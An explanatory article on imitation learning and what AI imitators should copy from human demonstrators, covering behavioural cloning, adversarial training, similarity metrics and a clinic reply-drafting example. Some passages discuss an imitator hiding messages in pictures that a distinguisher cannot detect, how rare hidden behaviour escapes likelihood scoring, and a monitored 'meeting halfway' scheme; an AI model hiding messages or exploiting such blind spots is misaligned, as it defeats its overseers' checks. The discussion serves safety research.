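# Imitating humans: which behaviours an AI system should copy, and what else comes with them

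## What it means for a machine to imitate a person

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a skill from records of others using it. Engineers don't have to write rules for the task or define a score for doing it well, because the system learns from the records instead. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy assigns a probability to each action the system could take in each situation. Robots and cars were among the first applications. ALVINN, a driving system from the late 1980s, turned visual input into steering commands by copying a human driver. Engineers have since applied imitation learning to video games, medical treatment decisions and, on a far larger scale, text.

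The *demonstrator* is the person, or sometimes the system, whose behaviour is copied. The *imitator* is the system trained to behave as the demonstrator would. Technical papers often call the demonstrator an "expert", though not all demonstrators are skilled. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that an expert who performs badly can pass errors and biases on to the imitator.

A machine and a person never do exactly the same thing, so someone has to decide which differences matter. A *similarity metric* is a rule that does this by scoring how closely the two behaviours match. Suppose a person sets a table with the right hand and a robot sets it identically with the left. The robot scores perfectly if the metric compares the finished tables, but poorly if it compares arm movements. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), used the term for the imitation of humans in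 *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*. She noted that an imitator will by default try to reproduce every aspect of human behaviour, even if its makers care much more about some aspects than others.

### Three ways to train an imitator

A hypothetical clinic wants a service that drafts replies to patients' messages, and it has 10,000 past messages and the replies its nurses wrote. The nurses are the demonstrators and the service is the imitator. *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of robots and other agents that act in physical settings, lists behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation as the three most prominent approaches to this kind of problem.

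Behavioural cloning is the oldest and simplest method. The clinic's engineers show the model each patient's message and adjust it to give a higher probability to the reply the nurse wrote. Let s be the situation, a the demonstrator's action, and π(a|s) the probability that the imitator gives to that action. Training looks for the policy π that minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over all the recorded pairs. The logarithm penalises confident misses heavily. If the imitator gave the demonstrator's action a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. The imitator never acts during this training and sees only situations that the demonstrator met. *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that it may make up an action in a situation that the demonstrations do not cover.

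Adversarial training replaces the fixed similarity formula with a trained judge. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) took the idea from image generation, where researchers were already training two networks against each other. One network is the imitator, and the other, the *distinguisher*, receives actions from both the imitator and the demonstrator and estimates how likely each is to have come from the demonstrator. The two take turns training. The distinguisher gets better at telling the sources apart, then the imitator shifts towards the actions that the distinguisher misattributed to the demonstrator. Ideally, this continues until the distinguisher can do no better than chance. The Turing test is similar, but with a human judge. At the clinic, the distinguisher would try to pick the machine's drafts out of a pile of nurses' replies. Training does not correct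 differences that the distinguisher cannot detect. Arbital's wiki entry *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives examples of a difference that can be detected and one that may not be. A distinguisher can check a Sudoku solution and so expose an imitator that cannot solve Sudokus, but it may be unable to find a message hidden in the pixels of a picture.

With inverse reinforcement learning, engineers first try to infer the demonstrator's goals by searching for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to situations or actions, under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. They then use that function for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. From the nurses' replies, this method might infer that a fast referral for chest pain matters a great deal and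 the length of the message hardly at all. The finished service could then write messages that no nurse would have written. The inferred reward may not be the right one, since more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that different assumptions lead to different reward models.

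### From labelled data to language models

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was a dominant way of training machine learning systems, even though only a small minority of researchers in the field describe their work as imitation learning. Object recognition systems copy the people who label photographs, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. If the labellers regularly call a wolf a husky, a system that learns from them scores best by doing the same. Christiano granted that imitation is not always a useful way to think about such training, and named two exceptions, reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, where the system pursues an externally defined objective.

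Language models fit his description closely. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sun and van der Schaar show how this maps onto the vocabulary of imitation. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the old text with that token added. Given "The color of the sky", the model picks "is". The text is now "The color of the sky is", and the model picks "blue".

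*Pre-training* applies behavioural cloning to a very large body of text, most of it written by people. At each position the model predicts what comes next, and training raises the probability of what the author wrote. The demonstrators are millions of authors who disagree widely, so the resulting model hardly resembles any one person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pre-training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. The paper presents this as a theory and gives evidence from models' behaviour and internals.

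*Fine-tuning* continues training with the same formula on a much smaller set of chosen examples, usually prompts paired with answers that experts wrote. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as training a model to imitate expert behaviour and groups it with the behavioural cloning of early driving systems. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to fine-tuning, after a few thousand examples the model's output takes on their format, their phrasing and the general shape of a good answer. The clinic would most likely build its service this way, by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on the 10,000 replies.

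If training stopped there, a chatbot would only imitate. Developers of current systems add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. For conversation, the scores are usually based on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers accordingly. Sun and van der Schaar explain that this method is appealing because most people can choose the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. In mathematics and programming, a rule can often check the result directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards of this kind, began to produce long chains of reasoning and correct itself, behaviours that Sun and van der Schaar consider difficult to induce through imitation alone.

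The word "imitator" therefore no longer fully describes a current system. *What Broke & Why* says that fine-tuning can teach anything somebody can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge, and that an imitator becomes at best as good as its demonstrator. This is a little too strict for the field as a whole, since Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe methods designed to correct for a poor demonstrator, though these add some mechanism to plain copying. Reinforcement learning was one of Christiano's exceptions in 2016. Ten years later it plays the predominant role in training the most advanced language models, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* reports. Still, it starts from a model that imitation has already shaped, and a common version penalises the model for drifting far from a reference model. What the model copied in the first two phases is therefore likely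 to affect how the final system behaves.

### The question of what to copy

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an agenda of eight research problems, one of which was "robust human imitation". In that agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues started from the difficulty of writing down by hand a goal that a very capable system could pursue without doing harm. They suggested that the system could instead "do what a trusted human would have done", given some time to think. If it did this correctly, they argued, the result would be no worse than if the trusted human had had the system's capabilities. In a MIRI talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said the appeal was that one might use the machine's cognitive advantages while it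 mostly keeps to fairly normal strategies.

MIRI's announcement of the agenda, *New paper*, placed human imitation at one end of a scale and fully autonomous, superhumanly capable systems at the other. A system at the imitation end does only what its users would do or would tell it to do. MIRI saw this as a tradeoff in which developers give up some of the benefits of advanced AI in exchange for milder failures. It also acknowledged that strict human imitation probably could not be implemented efficiently.

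In Taylor and colleagues' simple version of the problem, a system trains on a large collection of one person's earlier answers, then must answer a series of questions in ordinary language as that person would. They wanted a measurable objective on which better imitation always scores higher, and some statistical guarantee that the answers would eventually be reliably good. They saw several obstacles. A careless definition might reward the system for operating on the person's brain to find out what they would have done. Inferring a reward from behaviour assumes that people pursue one, but humans, they wrote, are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent and immoral. And to imitate an engineer working on a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a system that does the engineering directly.

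The agenda calls for a score that rises with the quality of the imitation, but it doesn't specify which features make an imitation good. One option is to copy everything. In the purest version of this, the copycat proposal, a system predicts what its user would do and then does it. This becomes a problem when the system isn't capable enough to match the user. Christiano observed in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates an objective it cannot meet. Another option is to copy only selected results. The makers might also want the system to copy the demonstrator's reasoning, because they trust it more than any single answer.

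*Outcome imitation* means copying what the demonstrator produced, by any internal method. *Process imitation* means also copying the steps, reasons or learning that led to it. A pocket calculator and a child doing long division may both get 17, but only the child follows the teacher's steps.

*Rational imitation for robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes how infants, depending on the circumstances, copy both an action and its effect or only the goal the demonstrator intended. Meltzoff and Williamson, reviewing research on child development, add that infants sometimes complete what an adult visibly tried and failed to do, matching neither the adult's movements nor the result. Vanderelst and Winfield called the choice of what to imitate one of the outstanding problems in robotic imitation.

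At the clinic the choice is a practical one. The 10,000 invented replies contain at least six kinds of thing:

- advice, such as to rest, drink plenty and write again if the fever lasts more than three days;
- referrals to a doctor, a pharmacist or the emergency department;
- a tone, mostly warm and sometimes hurried;
- typing errors;
- first-person remarks, such as "I had the same after my second child" or "I'm on shift until six";
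- mistakes, among them a wrong dose and a warning sign that the nurse overlooked.

Behavioural cloning on the full text counts all six and weights them by how much text they take up rather than by what they mean for the patient, so a misspelt greeting and a wrong digit in a dose each count for about one token. A metric restricted to advice and referrals would ignore the typing errors, but it would also ignore tone and would still reward copying the wrong dose, because a dose is advice. Process imitation would need information that the replies mostly lack: what the nurse had read in the patient's record, whether they had consulted a colleague, and which explanations they had ruled out before starting to type.

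## Choosing which features of the behaviour must match

The clinic could copy every feature of the behaviour instead of choosing among them, as in the copycat proposal. Christiano sees the main advantage of a copycat as that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, and one can make this argument without a theory of how the system works inside. Researchers dispute how well the argument holds for very powerful systems, but the proposal already has problems in a simple example with a robot and a few blocks.

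Christiano first dealt with some objections that he thought he could answer. One is that a person is never quite in the machine's situation, so he imagined the user operating the machine by remote control, with outputs in exactly the machine's format. The user may still know things that the machine's sensors miss. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a demonstrator "inimitable" because the imitator can learn only the average of the demonstrator's actions. Another objection is that some tasks, such as steering a robot's joints by hand, are too hard for people. For these, Christiano suggested copying a person who has help from another AI system. One system performs the basic motions, and a second learns from the person how to string them together.

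He could not answer the objection that people and machines have different abilities, so a machine that outdoes people in many respects may still be unable to match them in others. Yudkowsky went further and argued that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar could not distinguish from that of the master Shuusaku than one that would beat him.

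### When the closest copy always fails

In Christiano's example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. Or it can let the pile collapse, which looks almost exactly like the person's failure. The robot's owner would presumably prefer that it stack the blocks slowly than let them collapse. Christiano claimed that under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, the robot should fail every time.

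The example has three possible outcomes (a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse), and f is the share of trials in which the robot fails.

One natural criterion is the chance that the person and the robot do the same thing in a given trial. They can match only when both fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × f, where f is the robot's failure rate. A robot that fails as often as the person matches the person in 0.25% of trials, and one that always fails does so in 5%.

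Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities fits another. It is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, where P and Q are the probabilities that the first and second distributions give to each outcome. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. The result depends on which distribution comes first. If the robot's does, any chance of a slow stack makes the divergence infinite, because the person never stacks slowly and Q is zero. Only a robot that always fails gets a finite value, ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

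Behavioural cloning uses the other direction, with the person's distribution as P. The person usually stacks fast and the robot never does, so the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does and cannot be used to rank its options. In practice, a trained model rarely gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero. If it gives a fast stack some tiny, fixed probability, the only part of the penalty that can still change is −0.05 × ln f, which is smallest when the robot fails as often as it can.

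The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Adversarial training in its original form lowers this divergence if the distinguisher is optimal. A robot that fails in 5% of trials scores 0.66 and one that always fails scores 0.59, so the robot that always fails again counts as the closer match.

| Criterion | Robot fails 5% of the time | Robot always fails |
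|---|---|---|
| Chance that both do the same thing | 0.25% | 5% |
| Divergence from robot to human | infinite | 3.0 nats |
| Divergence from human to robot | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.66 nats | 0.59 nats |
| Best accuracy of a distinguisher | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The last row is a partial exception to Christiano's claim. Suppose a distinguisher sees one trial, which is equally likely to come from the person or the robot. A fast stack must be the person's and a slow stack must be the robot's. If the pile collapses, the best guess is the robot (or a coin toss, if both fail equally often), and that guess is wrong in 2.5% of all trials. This holds for any robot failure rate of 5% or more, so the robot can't reduce the distinguisher's accuracy by failing more often. It can, however, change the distinguisher's confidence. If the robot always fails, the distinguisher is slightly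 unsure in more than half of all trials, whereas if the robot fails 5% of the time, the distinguisher is completely unsure in one trial in twenty. The total uncertainty is greater when the robot always fails, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower.

Christiano pointed out that the right behaviour here is something the person never does. So in this case the copycat can't offer the guarantee that made it attractive, and the owner wouldn't want that guarantee anyway.

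One reply is to choose a distance that accounts for how different the outcomes are. Suppose the designers assign one point for replacing a fast stack with a slow one, and ten points for replacing a stack with a collapse or a collapse with a stack. The distance is the smallest average number of points needed to turn the person's record into the robot's. Constant failure now scores 9.5 points, while a robot that stacks slowly but fails in 5% of trials scores 0.95. But a slow robot that never fails scores 1.45, because it also differs from the person's record in the 5% of trials where the person dropped the blocks. This distance avoids the absurd result of favouring constant failure, but it still counts the person's mistakes as something to copy. It also requires somebody to say how far apart any two outcomes are, which is easy for blocks and much harder for answers written in English.

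Researchers now call this situation *misspecification*, when no behaviour available to the imitator matches the demonstrator's everywhere. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) stress that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the resulting error. They consider misspecification common. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver reads at a junction, and a robot arm without a sense of touch may bring a peg close to a hole but be unable to insert it as a person would. They argue that, since the imitator has to make some mistakes, it must try things out to learn which mistakes are serious.

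Not every metric makes that distinction. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) also considers demonstrators whom the imitator cannot match, but it scores a policy by the probability that it departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run, so a harmless departure counts as much as a disastrous one. This score suits settings where any departure could be dangerous, but it would suit the block-stacking robot poorly, because that robot has to depart from the person to be useful.

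### Matching selected features

Taylor, writing as jessicat, thought it inefficient to imitate every aspect of the behaviour equally well. She suggested selective metrics, including *moment matching*. A moment here is the average of some feature of the behaviour, and the imitator has to reproduce only the chosen averages.

Her simplest case is a person who answers a question with a number. A predictor learns to output a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, that gives high probability to the person's past answers. The imitator then draws its answer from that curve. It copies only the mean and spread of the person's answers.

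Suppose the clinic's nurses rate the urgency of a message from 0 to 100, and the patient writes of a "tight chest". Half of the nurses think it is a cold and answer 0, and the other half suspect a heart problem and answer 100. The mean and standard deviation are both 50, and the fitted Gaussian reproduces them exactly. Yet 32% of the answers drawn from it fall below 0 or above 100, outside the range of the nurses' answers. Another 16% fall between 40 and 60, indicating a moderate urgency that no nurse had in mind. Matching the share of nurses who gave each answer would have avoided both problems.

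Taylor's more ambitious example is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The predictor outputs a reward function, and the imitator assumes the person pursues that reward imperfectly and acts as such a person would. She observed that this is also moment matching, because the reward is built from features of the situations, and fitting it amounts to matching how often the person moves between situations with different features.

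*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why matching averages can be enough. If the demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, an imitator with the same average features earns the same reward, even if nobody knows the weights. Many rewards produce such a match, and a common way to choose among them is the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, the imitator matches the demonstrator's averages and is "as random as possible otherwise" (*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, 2026).

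A model trained to imitate someone's walk to the station can choose among three routes. One crosses a neighbour's lawn and takes 8 minutes, one follows the pavement and takes 10, and a longer one takes 12. The walker always takes the pavement. The designers list duration as the only feature to match, so the model gives each route a probability proportional to e^(w × minutes), where w is a learned weight. Training adjusts w until the model's mean duration equals the walker's, which is 10 minutes. This happens at w = 0, where all three routes are equally likely and the mean is (8 + 10 + 12)/3 = 10. The model then matches the walker's mean duration exactly, but it crosses the lawn a third of the time, which the walker never does.

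Adding a second feature, whether the route crosses the lawn, solves the problem. The walker never crosses it, which rules out the 8-minute route, and a mean of 10 minutes then rules out the 12-minute route. But someone had to think of including this feature. The guarantee in the *Primer* assumes that the list of features includes everything the walker cares about, and the demonstrations alone don't show whether it does.

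Designers face the same choice in a newer form of the method. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a class of possible rewards, and train the imitator to do well on whichever reward leaves it furthest behind the demonstrator. For a self-driving car, they suggest, the class might include staying near the centre of the lane and obeying the speed limit. This protects the imitator against a wrong guess about how much each feature matters, but not against the omission of a feature from all the rewards.

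jessicat was herself unsure how safe selective metrics are. Wherever the system does not do a task as a person would, she wrote, it may be acting dangerously. Her hope was that a crude model of the person would not be wrong in a harmful way, and she wanted to see whether imitation based on inferred rewards could behave dangerously in some realistic case. The lawn is a mild example of how it might.

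### The same effect in a different place

Roboticists faced the problem of choosing features well before this, because a robot's body is rarely like its demonstrator's. They called it the *correspondence problem*. In Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, the imitator, whose body may differ from the demonstrator's, must find its own actions that lead through the same sub-goals. The paper distinguishes three things that could correspond: actions, states and effects. For a robot arm with a brush at its tip, the actions are changes in its joint angles, the state is its posture, and the effect is the line of paint it leaves. An arm that copies every change of angle but starts from a different posture will paint a different line.

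How finely the imitator divides the demonstration into sub-goals also matters. In *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn compare a dance lesson with painting a wall. A pupil who just walks to the spot where the dance instructor finished has imitated the end result, but most judges would not be impressed. When painting a wall, the order of the brushstrokes is irrelevant, and a wider brush or a ladder is fine. Someone who copies the painter's arm movements perfectly but stands too far from the wall gets no paint on it.

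To study this, they had chess pieces imitate one another's movements on a board. A queen made a series of moves, and each of the other pieces tried to follow using only the moves its own rules allow. The imitators worked at one of three levels of detail:

- *end point*, where only the final square counts;
- *trajectory*, where the square at the end of each move counts;
- *path*, where every square the queen passed over counts.

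A rook imitating the queen followed its detours when copying the trajectory, but skipped them when copying only the end point. A bishop could not reach the queen's final square because that square was the wrong colour, but when copying the path, it visited every square of its own colour along the way.

The measure of distance also affected how closely the king followed the queen's trajectory. With a metric that adds the horizontal and vertical distances, the king stayed close to her trail. With one that counts only the larger of the two, it wandered off the trail but still reached every sub-goal. Some pieces got stuck because the imitators chose each move to reduce the distance immediately. A knight, for example, needs three moves to reach an adjacent square, and it never found that sequence.

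Even if only the effect counts, there are several effects to choose from. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, recorded a person arranging three coloured blocks on a surface and had simulated robots imitate the arrangement from different starting positions. A robot could match how far each block moved, where it ended up, or where it lay in relation to the other blocks. For rotation, it could match either the turn itself or the final orientation.

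Suppose a person slides a cup from 10 cm to 20 cm away from the edge of a table, and the robot's cup starts at 15 cm. The robot's cup should end up at 25 cm to match the displacement, or at 20 cm to match the final position. If the robot's cup had also started at 10 cm, both rules would have produced the same result, and an observer couldn't have told which one the robot was using. The paper makes the general point that the metrics can be distinguished only when the starting conditions differ, and that it is then impossible to satisfy all of them at once. It allows designers to combine metrics with weights, but a compromise may satisfy none of them. With equal weights, the cup would stop at 22.5 cm, which matches neither the displacement nor the position.

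In these experiments the researchers supplied the metrics by hand. They hoped that later systems would use repeated demonstrations, or signals such as pointing, to work out which effects the person cared about.

### What the weights can and cannot do

jessicat also suggested combining several scores for imitators that output probabilities. A *proper scoring rule* is a score for predicted probabilities that is best, on average, when the predictor gives the true probabilities. It is *strictly proper* if no other prediction does as well. The logarithmic penalty in behavioural cloning is strictly proper. Taylor noted that the sum of two proper scoring rules is itself proper, so designers could score an imitator both on the probability it gives to the person's actual behaviour and on how well its moments match, "according to some weighting".

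When a weighted sum of scoring rules is strictly proper, a higher weight on a feature gives it more influence over the imitator only while the match is imperfect. Let p be the true probabilities of the person's behaviour and q the imitator's, and let A(q) and B(q) be the average scores under the two rules, with higher being better. Both rules are proper, so A and B are each highest when q = p, and so is the total uA(q) + vB(q) for any positive weights u and v. If A is strictly proper, any other q scores lower on A and cannot make up the loss on B. The best q is therefore p, whatever the weights are.

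At the clinic, suppose that nurses refer 30% of a certain type of message to a doctor and misspell the greeting in 10% of their replies. The service predicts both rates, and each prediction is measured with a logarithmic score. A service that gets both right loses nothing, whatever the weights. But suppose the service can learn only one of the rates and predicts 50% for the other. If it neglects the greetings, it loses an average of 0.37 nats per message. If it neglects the referrals, it loses only 0.08, because 50% is much closer to 30% than to 10%. With equal weights, a service that predicts only the misspellings correctly therefore scores better than one that predicts only the referrals correctly. To reverse that order, the designers have to weight referrals more than about four and a half times as heavily as greetings.

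Weights determine which features a limited imitator prioritises, and they matter a great deal because real imitators are limited. They don't affect a perfect imitator, which would still copy everything that a strictly proper rule covers, including the misspelt greetings.

To make the service indifferent to a feature, the designers must leave it out of the score altogether. Every misspelling rate from 0% to 100% then scores the same, so the rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper. How the service writes the greetings will depend on whatever else shaped it. If the designers want the service to do better than the nurses, no proper scoring rule for predicting the nurses' behaviour will help. By definition, no prediction scores better on average under such a rule than the nurses' true probabilities, which include the probability of a wrong dose. To improve on the nurses, the designers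 need a different target, such as corrected examples or a separate check on the result.

### Catching unsolved puzzles and hidden messages

The training method also affects which mistakes go unnoticed. The makers can train the imitator with a score for its predicted probabilities (a likelihood score) or with a distinguisher. Arbital compares the two for a system that answers questions in text.

A distinguisher easily exposes a wrong Sudoku solution, but likelihood scoring, which Arbital calls *retrodiction*, is much less informative here. If the imitator gives the person's correct solution a probability of one in 10^20, the penalty is about 46 nats. That would be an astonishingly good score for predicting a page of prose, but it is terrible for a Sudoku with one solution, because anyone who can solve the puzzle would score close to zero. It is hard to tell from the score alone whether the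 imitator is doing badly in an absolute sense, because the score doesn't measure how predictable the person was.

A distinguisher may miss messages hidden in pictures, but likelihood scoring penalises them even if nobody finds them. The imitator's probabilities over all possible pictures must sum to one, so any probability it gives to pictures with messages leaves less for the pictures the person actually makes. If half of its pictures carry messages, the penalty rises by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per picture.

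Arbital concludes that likelihood scoring has no problem with hidden messages. This is true if the imitator gets a perfect score, but likelihood scoring protects only weakly against rare behaviour. An imitator that hides a message in one picture out of a thousand loses only 0.001 nats per picture, which could easily go unnoticed among its other errors.

Adversarial training also requires less of the imitator than likelihood scoring does. In adversarial training, the imitator only has to produce a convincing answer, so it can score well by using any efficient way of imitating the person. In likelihood scoring, it must also show that it gave the person's actual answer a high probability, and according to Arbital, there is no known guarantee that this is feasible whenever imitation is. Similarly, someone may be able to forge a signature convincingly but be unable to calculate how likely each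 possible signature is.

Neither method solves the blocks problem. The likelihood score is the divergence from human to robot, and adversarial training leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both treat the demonstrator's behaviour as fixed.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's fallback was to have the robot maximise either a reward inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this sensible and the only response that was really understood at the time, but he wanted to avoid some of the problems that maximisation can bring. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the alternative, in which a person who knows that a machine will copy them does the task in a way the machine can copy.

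The proposal is a game with three players. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI system that will learn the task, and Eva is another AI system that acts as the distinguisher.

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva examines the two results and guesses which is Hugh's.
3. Arthur adjusts his behaviour to look more like Hugh. He knows nothing else about the task.
4. Hugh adjusts his behaviour to look more like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

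In the first round with the blocks, Hugh stacks them in three seconds and Arthur knocks the pile over, so Eva easily tells them apart. Hugh cannot imitate the collapse, because he has to succeed, but he notices that his speed gives him away and gradually slows to ten seconds. Slow stacking now looks like Hugh's work, and Arthur can do it too. If Arthur keeps failing, Eva will identify him every time, because only he fails. The game settles with both of them stacking slowly. Hugh's record now includes slow stacking, which it lacked at first, because he changed how he stacks.

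The method works for any task within what Arbital calls the *intersection* of Hugh and Arthur, meaning that both can do it without Eva being able to tell them apart. The intersection may be much weaker than either player. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection cannot move at all because they have no way of moving in common. The game can also get stuck where Hugh cannot succeed while looking like Arthur, or where Arthur cannot look like Hugh.

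Eva must be good enough to tell success from failure, or Arthur can fail undetected. Hugh must also be able to understand her, because otherwise he cannot know what to change. Arbital suggests giving him detailed feedback so he can learn by trial and error, using a model whose workings he can inspect, or training Eva to explain her judgments. Hugh may need AI assistants of his own. Experience with adversarial training shows that Eva and Arthur have to stay roughly equal in ability. Anything Eva cannot detect, such as a message hidden in a picture, remains as invisible as before.

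Playing the game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time. In Arbital's version for everyday use, Arthur usually just acts. Occasionally, either at random or when another system suspects an error, the process pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh, who hasn't seen that action, comes up with one that should pass for Arthur's, and Eva has to say which is which. If she is right, she gains a point and Arthur loses one. If she is wrong, the reverse happens. Because Arthur acts as if any decision might be checked, a few checks are meant to govern all of them.

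According to Arbital, it is reassuring that Hugh is the only player who tries to bring about a result in the world. Arthur only tries to pass for him. If Eva can recognise an action with catastrophic consequences, she will attribute it to Arthur, so he has a reason to avoid it. How reassuring this is depends on how many such actions Eva can recognise.

### Demonstrators that learn to be copied

Arbital's article proposes the idea but reports no experiment. Roboticists have since tested a closely related idea, with a trained program as the demonstrator. In simulation, they commonly train a *teacher* that has access to exact positions and distances, and then a *student* that sees only camera images and learns to copy the teacher. The teacher often relies on information that the student lacks. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, trained the teacher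 to take the student into account by subtracting a penalty from its usual task reward. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's action distribution and the one predicted for the student.

The simplest test was a maze with a safe path through lava. The teacher could see the path, but path and lava looked the same to the student. A teacher trained without the penalty went through the maze, and students that tried to follow it failed. With the penalty, the teacher learned to walk around the maze. This route was worse for the teacher, but the student could copy it and reached the goal in every test run.

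In a harder task, a simulated drone had to avoid pillars using a camera. Students succeeded in 46% of flights when the teacher adapted to them and in 38% when it did not. Adapted teachers learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, which kept the obstacles in view. For a robot arm opening a drawer, the success rates were 88% and 61%, and the adapted teachers kept the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle. The drone result is the weaker of the two because it comes from only three training runs for each method, and the variation between runs was about as large as the difference between methods. In both tasks, nearly all the teachers succeeded almost every time, with or without the penalty, so a teacher's own success rate is a poor guide to how well a student can learn from it.

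Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by hand in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*. They wrote a scripted teacher to produce demonstrations for a robotics competition, then examined how its students failed. One of the five tasks was to insert a letter-shaped peg into a slot with 4 mm of clearance. The teacher paused briefly to let the peg settle. The student had no memory, so once it stopped, it kept seeing the same picture, which the demonstrations had labelled "hold", and never moved on. One network scored 0 out of 240, typically holding a correctly placed peg until time ran out.

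Another of the teacher's habits caused failures in a task with a switch. The teacher always began its push exactly 4 cm above the point of contact, so the student learned to push down by 4 cm instead of pushing until it reached the switch, and it missed when it started slightly too high. The team shortened the pauses, varied the starting height, and had the teacher demonstrate errors and how to recover from them. The official score for the letter task rose from 0.44 to 0.82 and then to 0.88.

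The teacher had never meant to demonstrate a pause or a fixed distance as part of the skill. A similarity metric on actions cannot distinguish such habits from the skill itself, so the most reliable fix was to remove them from the demonstrations. It is uncertain how much each change contributed, because the team introduced several together and used 32% more data for the step from 0.44 to 0.82. One comparison suggests that the amount of data was not the main cause. With an intermediate version of the dataset that had 6% fewer examples than the previous one, successes in the team's own test rose from 34 to 61 out of 80. All these results come from simulation.

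A program's demonstrations are easier to change than a person's. Someone can edit a script in a few minutes, but a nurse who has to write in an unfamiliar way must first understand why and then remember to do it.

### A specification for the clinic

The clinic's engineers can now write down what should count as a match before training. For each feature of the 10,000 replies, they decide whether the service should copy it, ignore it or improve on it. One reasonable specification follows.

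| Feature | Decision | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | Copy | Score the destination separately from the text, with a weight far above that of wording. Compare the share of messages sent to each destination, symptom by symptom. |
| Advice | Copy | Count a reply as a match if it gives the same instructions and the same time limits, in any wording. |
| Warm tone | Copy | Use warm replies as the examples of style. |
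| Hurried tone | Improve on | Have nurses rewrite the hurried replies that they would have liked to write at more length. |
| Typing errors | Ignore | Correct them before training and leave spelling out of the comparison with the nurses. |
| First-person remarks | Ignore | Delete remarks about children, illnesses and shifts before training. |
| Wrong doses | Improve on | Have a pharmacist correct the examples, and check the service's doses against a dosing table. |
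| Missed warning signs | Improve on | Have a doctor review the examples, and test the service on messages with known warning signs. |

To ignore typing errors and personal remarks, the engineers have to remove them from the training examples as well as leave them out of the evaluation. Otherwise, behavioural cloning on the full text would still teach the service to produce them.

The first row includes shares because of the tight chest case. If half of the nurses would send a patient to the emergency department and half would recommend rest, a service that suggests a pharmacist might match their average level of urgency and agree with none of them. Matching the shares prevents this, but the service would then give each answer half the time, and one of the answers may be dangerous. Where nurses disagree sharply, the engineers should ask a doctor which answer is right and move the case from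 "copy" to "improve on".

The specification also needs to cover what the service should do when it cannot do what a nurse would have done. A nurse who is unsure may telephone the patient and then write a confident reply. The service cannot telephone anyone, so if it imitates the written record as closely as possible, it will write an equally confident reply without the call. Passing the message to a nurse would be better, but the 10,000 replies contain no examples of this, so copying them would not teach the service to do it. The clinic can borrow from Hugh and ask its nurses to answer a few hundred new messages using only the information the service will have, writing "a nurse will call you today" whenever that information is not enough.

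## Copying actions without the information behind them

A nurse's reply depends on more than the patient's message. Suppose many patients ask a clinic, "May I take ibuprofen?" The nurse checks each patient's chart, says no to the 20% who have kidney disease, and says yes to everyone else. An AI system trained by behavioural cloning to copy these replies gets the messages but not the charts. Its training data therefore pairs the same question with a yes 80% of the time and a no 20% of the time, without the information that explains the difference.

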